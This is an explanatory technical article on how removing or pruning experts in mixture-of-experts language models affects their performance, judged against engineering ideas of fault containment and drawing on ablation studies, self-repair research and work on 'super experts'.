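# Expert ablation and pruning as a test of fault containment in mixture-of-experts models

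## Mixture-of-experts layers and what it means to contain a fault

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many small networks, called experts, in the same layer and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. Many large language models use this design because it lets developers add parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, without a proportional increase in computation. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) presents a small open model of this kind, which uses 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Command A+, a much larger model from Cohere, uses 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters per token.

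This layout can be compared to engineered systems built from separate parts. If one expert handled French and another handled arithmetic, a fault in the French expert should harm only the model's French. Engineers call it fault containment when a failed part harms only the function it served. Researchers can test for it through ablation, which means disabling experts and measuring what the model loses. Developers do something similar in expert pruning, where they permanently remove experts to save memory. Hardware failures also remove experts, but nobody chooses which ones.

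### How one layer processes a token

Transformer language models process text in a stack of blocks. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers known as the residual stream, and each block updates it in two steps. First, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward step, which the experts perform in a mixture-of-experts model, transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it.

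For one token, the feed-forward step runs as follows:

1. The layer takes the token's residual-stream vector *h* and rescales it to a standard size, which gives the input *x*.
2. The router, a small learned function, computes a score for every expert from *x*.
3. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: positive numbers that add up to 1.
4. The layer keeps the *k* experts with the highest probabilities and skips the others. This is top-k routing.
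5. Each chosen expert processes *x*. The layer multiplies each output by that expert's weight and adds the products together.
6. The layer adds this sum to *h*, and the next block starts from the result.

In symbols:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i \, E_i(x) + \sum_{j} S_j(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert *i* and $g_i$ is its router weight. The last term covers shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. Some models, such as OLMoE, have none. The models trained in *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) have one shared expert and 127 routed ones, and the shared expert's output enters the sum unscaled.

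Models also differ in how they set the weights. In OLMoE, $g_i$ is the softmax probability taken over all 64 experts in the layer, so the weights of the eight chosen experts add up to less than 1. Other designs renormalise the chosen weights by dividing them by their sum.

The number of experts matters for any test that removes one. Muennighoff and colleagues compare OLMoE with Mixtral, an earlier open model with 8 experts per layer and 2 active. A Mixtral layer can form 28 different pairs of experts, while an OLMoE layer can form more than 4.4 billion different sets of eight. Removing one expert takes out an eighth of a Mixtral layer's experts but only a sixty-fourth of an OLMoE layer's. Each of OLMoE's 16 layers has its own experts, for a total of 1,024, and "removing an expert" normally means removing one of these from a single layer.

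The evidence is mixed on whether experts specialise as human experts do. Muennighoff and colleagues report that OLMoE's experts specialise by subject domain and by vocabulary, while Wang and colleagues find that experts in conventionally trained models mostly follow low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation. Developers usually add a training penalty for uneven use of the experts, which discourages narrow specialism. The type of specialism matters a great deal for containment. Texts on every subject contain prepositions, so the damage from losing a preposition expert is very unlikely to stay within one subject.

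### Three ways to remove an expert

Studies that speak of removing an expert do not all perform the same operation. A small example shows how far the operations can diverge.

Suppose a layer has four experts, uses *k* = 2 and renormalises the weights of the selected experts. For some token, the router gives the experts probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The first three experts would output 10, 2 and 4 (real outputs are vectors, so these numbers stand for a single entry). The weights of experts 1 and 2 become 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 and 0.30/0.75 = 0.4, so the intact layer outputs 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. An OLMoE-style layer, which does not renormalise, would output 0.45 × 10 + 0.30 × 2 = 5.1.

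Now remove expert 1.

| Method | Experts that contribute | Weights | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact layer) | 1 and 2 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 6.8 |
| Zeroing | 2 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Zeroing with renormalisation | 2 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Masking with rerouting | 2 and 3 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 2.67 |

Zeroing replaces the expert's output with zero and changes nothing else. The router still assigns 60% of the weight to expert 1, but that weight now multiplies zero. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) use this method in *From Observation to Intervention*, zeroing one expert at one token position at a time. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a variant that sets the expert's weight matrices to zero.

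Zeroing expert 1 with renormalisation redistributes its weight among the remaining experts. The output returns to a normal scale but still lacks whatever expert 1 would have added.

Masking with rerouting excludes the expert before the top-k choice, usually by setting its router score to minus infinity, so that the next-best expert takes its place. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) removes groups of experts from Command A+ in this way. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same operation in a recovery system for Huawei's cloud service, masking the experts that were on a failed chip.

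None of the three methods restores 6.8, and their ranking depends on the numbers in the example. If expert 3 had output −4 instead of 4, masking with rerouting would have given 0, the worst result in the table. The methods also measure different things. Zeroing measures the effect of losing an expert when the rest of the model does nothing to compensate. Masking with rerouting measures the combined effect of a fault and its repair, since the missing expert must be identified before it can be masked. A study that uses masking may therefore find the same model more robust than a study that uses zeroing, without the two results contradicting each other.

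Masking a score before the softmax causes another problem in models that do not renormalise over the chosen *k*, because the remaining probabilities all rise. In the example, masking expert 4, which this token never used, raises the weights of experts 1 and 2 from 0.45 and 0.30 to 0.50 and 0.33, and the output moves from 5.1 to 5.67. The effect will usually be small when one expert out of 64 is masked, but it can be large when many are. If the masked experts held half of the router's probability for a token, the weights of the remaining experts double. Some of the harm then comes from the method of removal and would not occur if the same experts simply output zero.

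### How a local change spreads

Whatever the method, removal changes the sum that the layer adds to the residual stream. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, write a block as two additions, which makes the consequences easy to follow:

$$a^{l} = h^{l-1} + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(h^{l-1}))$$

$$h^{l} = a^{l} + \text{MoE}(\text{LN}(a^{l}))$$

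The index *l* numbers the blocks, and LN is the rescaling step. If removing an expert in block *l* shifts one token's vector by δ, the block outputs $h^{l} + δ$, and nothing in the architecture prevents δ from passing beyond that layer.

The change δ spreads most directly through the later blocks. Each one starts from a vector that includes δ, so its attention step and its experts compute on a different input than they would have otherwise. The rescaling spreads the change further because it divides the whole vector by a measure of its overall size. If δ is large in only a few entries, all the other entries come out slightly different as well.

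Harm can also spread from one token to later ones, because the attention step for a later token draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, including the altered one. In the models considered here, attention never draws on later tokens, so the harm cannot reach earlier ones. The harm can also persist because a model that is generating text saves time by caching the results it needs for attention, and an altered entry stays in the cache for as long as the conversation uses it.

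A fault can spread in a third way, through the routers. Each router computes its scores from the residual stream, and top-k routing either runs an expert or skips it. Suppose that in some later layer the experts in second and third place have probabilities of 0.31 and 0.29. With *k* = 2, a shift of about 0.07 in the difference between their scores is enough to swap them and make the layer run a different expert. That expert works correctly, but the intact model would not have used it on this token.

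Finally, the change may alter the word the model produces. That word becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so a single wrong digit early in a calculation can spoil the rest. In *Geometric Routing*, zeroing one expert in one layer cut the probability of "brain" as the next word after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. A model sampling from those probabilities would often have written a different sentence.

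An experiment may block some of these routes. Many studies feed the model a fixed text and measure how well it predicts each next token. The correct text replaces whatever the damaged model would have written, so errors can't spread through generated words. Engmann and colleagues also exclude harm to later tokens, because they score the prediction at the same token where they zero the expert. Tests in which the model writes out a full solution keep every route open, but they take more compute and usually use fewer examples.

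A fault can spread along any of these routes, but it does not necessarily do harm. Later layers can outweigh or cancel a small change, and many altered vectors still lead to the same next word. How often this happens has to be measured.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

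In a mixture-of-experts model, the fault might be a dead chip or a deleted weight matrix, the error is the resulting change in the residual stream, and the failure, if one occurs, is a wrong answer to the user.

Engmann and colleagues measure two quantities that fit this distinction closely. For an expert *i* at token *t*, they record how far zeroing moves the layer's output, which they call the gap norm:

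$$\delta_i = \lVert y_t - y_t^{(-i)} \rVert$$

They separately record the change in loss, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token:

$$\Delta L_i = L_t^{(-i)} - L_t$$

The superscript (−*i*) marks the values without expert *i*. The gap norm measures the size of the error where it starts, and the change in loss shows how much of it reaches the model's prediction. An expert can have a large gap norm but a negligible effect on the loss.

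According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error turns into a failure depends on the system's redundancy, including redundancy that nobody designed, and on its behaviour. The system may never use the faulty part of its state, or may overwrite it in time. Both factors apply to mixture-of-experts models. A token in OLMoE passes through eight experts per layer, and if their contributions overlap, the other seven may compensate for a fault in one. Nobody built those experts as spares for one another, so engineers cannot rely on this protection as they would on a backup copy. It may work for ordinary text but fail on a hard problem.

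In the same taxonomy, a fault is dormant until some input activates it. A broken expert is therefore dormant for every token that the router sends elsewhere. In an OLMoE layer whose experts share the load evenly, each expert receives one token in eight. If tokens were independent, a passage of only 20 tokens would have a 93% chance of reaching the broken expert. Real tokens are not independent, so the true figure depends on how specialised the expert is. Wang and colleagues observe that standard models spread the tokens of a single input over so many experts that a whole task uses most or all of them. Dormancy alone would contain most faults if experts matched subjects, because a broken French expert would then lie idle through an English conversation.

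### What containment would require

The strictest definition of containment comes from the design of flight computers and similar machines. In *A design approach for ultrareliable real-time systems*, Harper, Alger and Lala (1991) divide a system into fault-containment regions. Each region must keep working correctly whatever goes wrong outside it, and a fault inside it must not make hardware outside it fail.

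Experts do not meet this standard in either direction, because an expert takes its input from a stream that every earlier layer has written to, and its output goes straight back into that stream. Experts also do not fail independently. *The Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz and Bauer, 2002), which describes a design for safety-critical controls in cars and aircraft, treats an entire chip as a single containment region because everything on it shares a power supply, a clock, a manufacturing process and a location. Large mixture-of-experts models rely on expert parallelism, which spreads the experts over many accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models), so one hardware failure disables a fraction of the experts at once. By the same reasoning, the natural unit of hardware failure is the accelerator with all the experts on it.

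A yes-or-no standard that every model fails is of little use for comparing models. Avižienis and colleagues offer a way round this. They define the dependence of one system on another as a matter of degree, running from complete independence to the point where any failure of the second brings down the first. Containment in a mixture-of-experts model can be graded in the same spirit, with four questions:

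- Does the loss stay with one function?
- Do other parts receive bad input?
- Does anything detect the failure?
- Can operators restore the failed part alone?

The question about function is hard to answer. Avižienis and colleagues speak of a partial failure when a system's specification lists several functions and the system still delivers some of them. No such list exists for experts, because nobody assigns each one a task such as handling French. Researchers have to infer what an expert does from the tokens it receives or from what breaks when it is removed.

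Builders of serving systems also disagree about whether a model with missing experts still counts as the same model. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference*, hold that a model with an unreachable expert is no longer the intended model, and their system resumes service only when every expert is available somewhere. Li and colleagues allow a large deployment to run without some experts if accuracy holds up. Sun and colleagues' rule is safer for an operator who has promised customers a particular model. But accuracy is the better guide for studying containment, because the stricter rule treats every missing expert as a fault in the whole model and so cannot separate a narrow loss from a broad one.

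Through the routes described above, a fault in one expert almost always alters the input to other parts of the model at least slightly, though the size of the change varies. Software engineers place barriers between services, such as bulkheads (separate pools of resources) and circuit breakers (switches that stop calls to a failing service). A standard mixture-of-experts layer has no comparable barrier between an expert and the sum of expert outputs.

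Detection depends heavily on the kind of fault. Avižienis and colleagues separate signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. A crashed chip is usually noticed because the other chips wait for an answer that never arrives. A zeroed expert gives no such sign, because zero is a valid number in a weighted sum and the result still has the right shape for the next layer. Detecting crashes also doesn't help with subtler faults. Sun and colleagues' system reacts to communication timeouts, and they exclude silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong numbers without crashing, from its scope.

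An expert's weights do not change while a model is in use, so operators can reload them from storage after a fault. Reloading them does not remove the text that the model wrote during the fault or correct any altered entries in the attention cache. Li and colleagues handle a related problem by restarting the interrupted step and computing the next token again, because resuming halfway through the layers could leave the cache inconsistent. Pruning can also be hard to reverse, because developers often train the remaining model further after removing experts. The remaining parts then adjust to the missing expert, so putting it back would not restore the original model.

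### Measuring the damage

Most of the available evidence is about whether removing experts harms only one function. A damage matrix is a convenient way to present this evidence. It has one row for each expert or group of experts removed, one column for each task, and the change in score in each cell. The numbers below are invented and show changes in percentage points.

| Group removed | Presumed function | Arithmetic | Code | French | History |
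|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arithmetic | −24 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| B | Code | −9 | −12 | 0 | −2 |
| C | French | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| D | History | −31 | −28 | −35 | −33 |
| Random group of equal size | None | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

On-target damage is the drop in performance on the task that the group is thought to serve, and off-target damage is the drop on all the others. Removing group A lowers arithmetic by 24 points and other tasks by at most 3, as containment predicts. Removing group B harms its own task, but it harms arithmetic almost as much. Removing group C harms French no more than removing experts at random, so there is no reason to think that it serves French in particular. Removing group D harms every task, as would happen if it contained a super expert, one of the very few experts whose removal degrades a model on nearly all tasks.

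To judge containment from such a table, Salomone and colleagues require that the on-target damage clearly exceed what random groups of the same size produce, and that the worst off-target damage be no more than a third of the on-target damage. Group A passes easily, with a worst off-target loss of 3 points and an on-target loss of 24. Group B fails, with losses of 9 and 12, but it would pass if the rule used the average off-target loss, which is only 3.7 points. The one-third threshold is a convention, and a small change in the data can reverse the result for groups close to it.

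It also matters when the researcher assigns each group its presumed function. Someone who waits for the results and assigns each group to whichever task suffers most will always find the largest loss on-target. Salomone and colleagues avoided this by fixing their six groups and presumed functions before removing anything. The matrix also shows damage only on the tasks tested. If a group also supports poetry and nobody tests poetry, the damage from removing that group will look better contained than it is.

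The cells need not hold test scores. Many studies use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for which lower is better. For a text of *T* tokens it is the exponential of the average loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In one of Salomone and colleagues' tests on Command A+, removing a group of experts associated with Arabic raised the average loss on Arabic text by 1.80, which took perplexity from 8.2 to 49. The largest off-target effect was on English, where the loss rose by 0.43, about a quarter of the rise on Arabic.

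Perplexity is popular because it takes little compute and needs no answer key, but it can be a misleading measure of how much ability a model has left. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, but its score on a standard set of mathematics problems fell from 97.6% to 4%.

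## Removing one expert at a time

Removing a single expert is the smallest fault that a mixture-of-experts model can have. The audit by Engmann and colleagues, the most detailed experiment on single removals, found that most removals did very little damage, even on tokens that the expert was processing. Containment could explain some of these results, but so could redundancy, where other parts of the model compensate for the missing expert. Distinguishing the two requires a test on several kinds of text, which the audit did not include.

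### The causal audit

Developers who prune models often decide what to remove from statistics that they gather while the model runs normally, such as how often the router picks each expert. Engmann and colleagues tested whether these statistics predict the harm that a removal causes. They used three models with many small experts per layer (layer numbers start at 0):

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Active per token | Shared experts | Layers tested |
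|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 0, 4, 7, 11, 15 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 60 | 4 | 1 | 0, 6, 12, 18, 23 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 | 1, 7, 13, 20, 26 |

For each routed expert they calculated four statistics: how often the router picks it, its average router weight when picked, the size of its activations, and how much those activations vary. Four statistics at five layers in three models give 60 combinations. For each combination, the test ran as follows:

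1. Sample 200 token positions from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
2. At each position, rank the active routed experts by the statistic.
3. Zero the highest-ranked expert and record the change in loss.
4. Restore it, zero the lowest-ranked expert and record the change again.
5. Check whether the first change is reliably larger than the second.

They expressed the result as Cohen's *d*, the average difference between the two changes divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect. Twenty tests per model would produce about one false positive at the usual threshold of 0.05, so they lowered the threshold to 0.0025. They also required agreement from a second test based on ranks, because a few extreme tokens have little effect on it.

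None of the 60 combinations passed, and every effect stayed below 0.23. The abstract by Engmann and colleagues on the conference website gives a bound of 0.17, but the full paper includes a value of 0.222 for the variability of activations in Qwen's last layer. That combination passed the first test but failed the second.

No statistic reliably predicted which removal would hurt more, but a weak link may still exist. With 200 positions, a true effect of 0.2 would pass the stricter threshold only about 40% of the time. In the full tables, 44 of the 60 effects are positive, including 14 of the 15 for activation size, but the combinations are not fully independent, so this is suggestive at best. The average effect for activation size is only about 0.07, which would make the ranking little better than chance at any one token. Engmann and colleagues claim only that no statistic has a reliably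 positive effect.

To show that their method could detect an effect, they repeated it using the router's weight for the specific token instead of an average over the whole text. This gave one significant result, in OLMoE's last layer (*d* = 0.231, p = 0.0013, against a threshold of 0.01). But the rank-based test gave p = 0.019, which misses that threshold. The rule that disqualified Qwen's 0.222 would also disqualify this result, so the control is weaker support than the abstract suggests.

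In OLMoE and Qwen, removing experts with higher router weights changed the layer's output more at every layer Engmann and colleagues checked. In OLMoE, the size of that change tracked the effect on the model's predictions only at the last layer. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) defines damage as the change in a layer's output after another expert replaces the removed one. It finds that a score that is quick to compute picks mostly the same experts as an exact calculation, with an overlap near 95% in most cases. The two results are compatible because they concern different stages of a fault. Easily computed statistics can predict the size of the error inside the model, but they are little help in predicting whether it becomes a failure.

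### Removing up to seven of eight experts

Engmann and colleagues also removed several experts from the same OLMoE layer. At each of 500 token positions, they zeroed the active expert with the highest router weight, then the top two, and so on, up to seven of the eight. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats.

| Layer | 1 removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | 7 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
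| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. A rise of one nat means that the model's probability for the correct next token has been divided by 2.72. If the intact model gives the correct token a probability of 60%, a rise of 0.083 nats lowers this to 55%, a rise of 0.155 to 51%, and a rise of 0.431 to 39%.

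In the earlier layers, removing almost all the active experts therefore makes little difference on average. In the last layer, removing one expert does about as much damage as removing seven in layer 9. The damage in the last layer grows steadily, with 0.082 nats from the first removal and another 0.073 from the second, although Engmann and colleagues describe the layer as breaking at two removals. If the experts could substitute for one another, the first few removals should have almost no effect and later ones a large effect. The steady rise fits better with each expert contributing something the others don't.

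The losses behind these averages are spread very unevenly across tokens. With seven experts gone, the median loss is below 0.02 nats in every layer, so at least half of the tokens barely change. But in the last layer, one token in twenty loses 2.633 nats or more, which makes the correct token roughly 14 times less likely, or worse. Those tokens contribute at least 0.13 nats of the 0.431 average. Even in layer 9, where the average looks small, the probability of the correct token falls by roughly half or more for one token in twenty.

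Rare large losses matter most when a model has to write a long answer, because one bad token can spoil the rest. *Don't Skip the Baseline* (2026) illustrates this with methods that save computation by running fewer experts per token. As the number of active experts fell, scores on two multiple-choice tests declined smoothly towards chance. Scores on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems that require a written solution, dropped towards zero past a certain point. For the Gemma 4 model, no method kept a reasonable score with fewer than three active experts. Strict marking exaggerates the drop, since a correct answer in the wrong format scores zero.

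### Redundancy and containment

Small average damage is a weak sign of containment because a loss concentrated in one task can have the same average as a loss spread across all of them. For example, in a test of ten tasks, removing one expert might lower the French score by 20 points and leave the rest unchanged, while removing another might lower every score by 2 points. The average loss is 2 points in both cases, but only the first loss is contained. Removing an expert that has a perfect duplicate causes no loss, so the test doesn't measure the damage that would occur if both failed.

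The audit cannot distinguish these cases because it pools results from many experts on one kind of text, without separating them by expert or comparing tasks. It also zeroes only experts that are active at the token being tested, so dormancy does not explain why the losses are small.

They also can't come mainly from the other experts in the same layer, because removing seven of eight leaves only the one with the lowest weight. Either the rest of the model makes up for the loss, or the layer's contribution was never essential for most tokens. The second explanation is plausible because a token that loses most of one layer's addition to the residual stream still carries everything the other layers added.

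The rare large losses are more interesting for containment. If removing a particular expert affected only one kind of token, such as chemical names, that expert would have a narrow function and the damage from losing it would be contained. If the affected tokens were simply the hardest in the text, they would be affected whichever expert failed. Engmann and colleagues report the size of these losses but do not sort the affected tokens by type.

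### Self-repair after ablation

Research on dense models, which have no experts, offers a possible reason why removals do so little harm. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how far that score falls when they remove the layer and let everything after it adjust.

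For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should normally be at least as large, because later layers also lose an input they may need. After a removal, a later attention layer often raised the preferred word's score more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which usually lower that score, lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together offset about 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues warned that a component can therefore be important even if removing it has little effect.

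Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on general text with individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They measured self-repair as the amount a head adds to the correct word's score minus the amount the score falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

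Possibly 30% of the effect came from the rescaling step. Removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, so rescaling amplifies whatever is left, including other evidence for the correct word. The same rescaling applies to the experts' outputs. Zeroing, the method used in the audit, changed the scale especially strongly for some heads. Rescaling could therefore explain part of the robustness in the audit, though nobody has measured how much.

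The most recent account, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), suggests that "repair" may be the wrong word. The paper examines how four dense models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict, and neurons further along counteracted this effect even in the intact model. When the researchers weakened the main signal in steps, the opposition weakened roughly in proportion, whereas a backup that switched on after a failure would have stayed flat and then jumped.

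Suppose a main neuron adds 10 points to the correct answer and a second neuron responds to it by subtracting 4, for a net contribution of 6. If the main neuron is removed, the second no longer subtracts its 4, so the model loses 6 points instead of 10. An observer who expected a loss of 10 might conclude that a backup had supplied the other 4, but no part of the model has taken over the lost function.

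The difference between these accounts matters for fault containment because a backup preserves a function after a fault, while a released counterweight only makes the loss look smaller than the component's direct effect would suggest. Ahmad and colleagues tested one kind of judgement, and neither they nor the earlier studies removed experts. Their results show how damage can stay small in principle, but do not establish that OLMoE's early layers work this way. A lack of later layers to compensate might also explain why OLMoE's last layer is more fragile. But Engmann and colleagues ran the progressive removals only on OLMoE, and they consider three models too few to explain the pattern.

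### Disabling tests on DeepSeekMoE

Two older tests show how much a model's design affects its redundancy. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) introduced a design that splits experts into smaller pieces and sets some aside as shared experts, which are meant to hold knowledge that every token needs. The tests used a 2-billion-parameter model that ran one shared expert and 7 of 63 routed experts for each token.

In the first test, the researchers disabled the shared expert and let the router choose an eighth routed expert instead, which kept computation the same. Loss on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which raised perplexity from about 6.1 to 11.2. A shared expert is thus a single point of failure by design. Engmann and colleagues did not disable shared experts, so their results for Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite do not show how those models would perform without them.

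In the second test, the researchers masked a fraction of the routed experts, choosing those with the highest router probabilities for each token, and let the router select from the rest. They compared DeepSeekMoE with a model based on GShard, an earlier design, that had the same loss before any experts were masked. DeepSeekMoE's loss rose more at the same fraction of masked experts, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that its experts are less redundant and so harder to replace.

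This suggests that a model tolerates the loss of an expert better when its experts overlap than when each does something unique. Specialised experts could still contain faults well if losing one affected only one function. The DeepSeekMoE tests do not settle that, because they report a single loss figure for all kinds of text. They also mask a different set of experts for every token, whereas a real fault disables the same experts throughout.

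### Single experts scored on several tasks

The direct way to test containment is to remove one expert at a time and measure the model's performance on several tasks. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) did this for all 256 experts in Mixtral's 32 layers in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*. Their nine tasks covered arithmetic, identifying five languages, and naming countries' capitals.

One study measured each expert's contribution using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. It removed experts in 1,000 random orders and averaged how much each expert's presence changed the score, given whichever others were still there. This can detect redundancy that is missed by removing each expert once from an intact model. If either of two experts is enough to solve a task, removing one doesn't change the score, so single removals give both experts zero credit,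 while Shapley values give each half. However, many of the measurements come from models that are missing dozens of other experts, so an expert's Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of a single fault.

In layers 0 to 5, the experts that mattered for one task tended to matter for all of them. In the later layers, experts' contributions remained similar among tasks of the same kind but differed sharply between kinds, which is what partial containment would look like. One expert in the first layer was important for all tasks. Removing it caused a 16% drop from an average accuracy of 87.8%, while removing all the other experts in that layer made no significant difference.

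Dixit and colleagues then removed experts in order of their value for arithmetic and tested Mixtral on GSM8K, where it normally scores about 65%. Removing the 70 least valuable experts lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing a single highly valuable one lowered it by a similar amount. Removing the 40 most valuable reduced accuracy to zero. Mixtral's experts therefore differ greatly in how redundant they are, so an average over all of them would describe few of them well.

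The evidence for containment in the later layers calls for some caution. The tests were small, with 15 sentences per language and 30 problems for each arithmetic operation. The tasks also differed in both subject and format, since one asked for a long number and the other for the name of a language. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons that contribute most to a given kind of text in six models. For similar content, the sets for multiple-choice questions and free writing overlapped by only 35%, compared with 61% to 67% between two samples in the same format. Some of the apparent separation between arithmetic and language in Mixtral may therefore be a separation between formats.

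Zhou and colleagues also suggest why one expert rarely corresponds to one subject. They looked at neurons that were among the most important for one type of text and no other. For any given type, about 11 of the 64 experts in an OLMoE layer held a disproportionate share of these neurons. Together they held 72%, or less than 7% each on average. The same experts also hold neurons for other subjects. If this is right, losing one expert would remove a small part of several abilities, so the damage would be mild but not contained.

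Narrower functions may describe experts better. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They had a language model describe what each expert does and wrote test sentences from the descriptions. In 80% of cases, the router did not send sentences meant for other experts to the expert under test. An expert that selective would be inactive for most text, which favours containment. But Herbst and colleagues measured how much each expert directly raised the score of an expected word, without removing the expert. The work on self-repair shows that this direct effect can differ greatly from the effect of removing an expert.

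*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) tested single facts by disabling a small set of experts for each question, rather than one at a time. It chose the experts by comparing languages in which a model answers the question correctly with languages in which it fails, then asked the question again with those experts disabled. As a control for off-target damage, it also disabled experts chosen for a different question. Disabling these control experts damaged answers only 2 to 3% more often than disabling random experts, while disabling the experts chosen for the question itself did significantly more damage.

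This is better evidence of containment than a small average loss, because it compares a removal's effect on the intended question with its effect on others. Even so, most facts survived. After the removals, GLM-4.5-Air could no longer answer 69 of the 381 questions (18%) in any language. The removals were also much less effective on questions the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. The best-known facts seem to be the most redundant, so a test that used only those facts would show little damage anywhere.

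## The few experts whose loss disables the whole model

An average over many harmless removals can hide a few disastrous ones. Su and colleagues found experts in several widely used models whose removal does this kind of damage, and called them super experts. Removing three super experts from the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, cut its score on the GSM8K school mathematics problems from 89.6% to 42.4%. Removing three random experts made almost no difference. Super experts support an attention mechanism that affects every token, so losing them harms not just one subject but almost everything the model does.

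### How to identify a super expert

Su and colleagues were looking for the source of massive activations. These are a few entries in the residual stream that can be up to 100,000 times larger than the rest. An expert's last step is a matrix called the down-projection, which produces the vector that the layer adds to the stream. The researchers ran text through each model and recorded the largest absolute value that each expert's down-projection produced. If $a_{l,e}$ is that value for expert *e* in layer *l*, a super expert has to meet three conditions:

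$$a_{l,e} > P_{99.5}, \qquad a_{l,e} > \tfrac{1}{10}\,a_{\max}, \qquad l \in L$$

Such an expert must have an output in the top 0.5% of all experts and more than a tenth of the largest output in the model. It must also be in one of the layers where massive activations form.

| Model | Experts | Super experts | Share | Layers (numbered from 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 3 | 0.05% | 1, 2, 3 |
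| DeepSeek-R1 | 15,677 | 10 | 0.06% | 8 to 35 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1,782 | 2 | 0.11% | 3, 4 |
| Mixtral | 256 | 1 | 0.39% | 1 |

The totals for the two DeepSeek models include shared experts. In Qwen3, the outputs of the three super experts reach 744, 540 and 430, and the next-largest output is 63.5. The output of Mixtral's single super expert reaches 5,600, and the next-largest is 302. The exact thresholds hardly matter when the gaps are this wide, and the counts for Qwen3, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Mixtral stayed the same when Su and colleagues varied them. They did not vary the threshold for DeepSeek-R1, and its tenth-largest output (67.0) is only slightly above the threshold (61.6), so its count of ten is less certain.

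The same experts also met the criterion on English, Chinese, mathematics, code, legal text and medical dialogue, whereas an ordinary specialist would become more or less active as the subject changed. The experts that met it were in the same positions before and after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and in all four versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B that Su and colleagues examined.

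### Removal results and random controls

Su and colleagues removed an expert by skipping it whenever the router picked it. They also ran two controls in which they removed the same number of other experts. They drew these at random from the whole model in the first control, and from the layers that contain the super experts in the second, to check whether early layers are fragile in general. The table shows average scores in per cent.

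| Model | Experts removed | Intact | Without super experts | Without random experts | Without random experts from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 | 60.2 |
| Mixtral | 1 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking mode | 3 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 | 75.5 |

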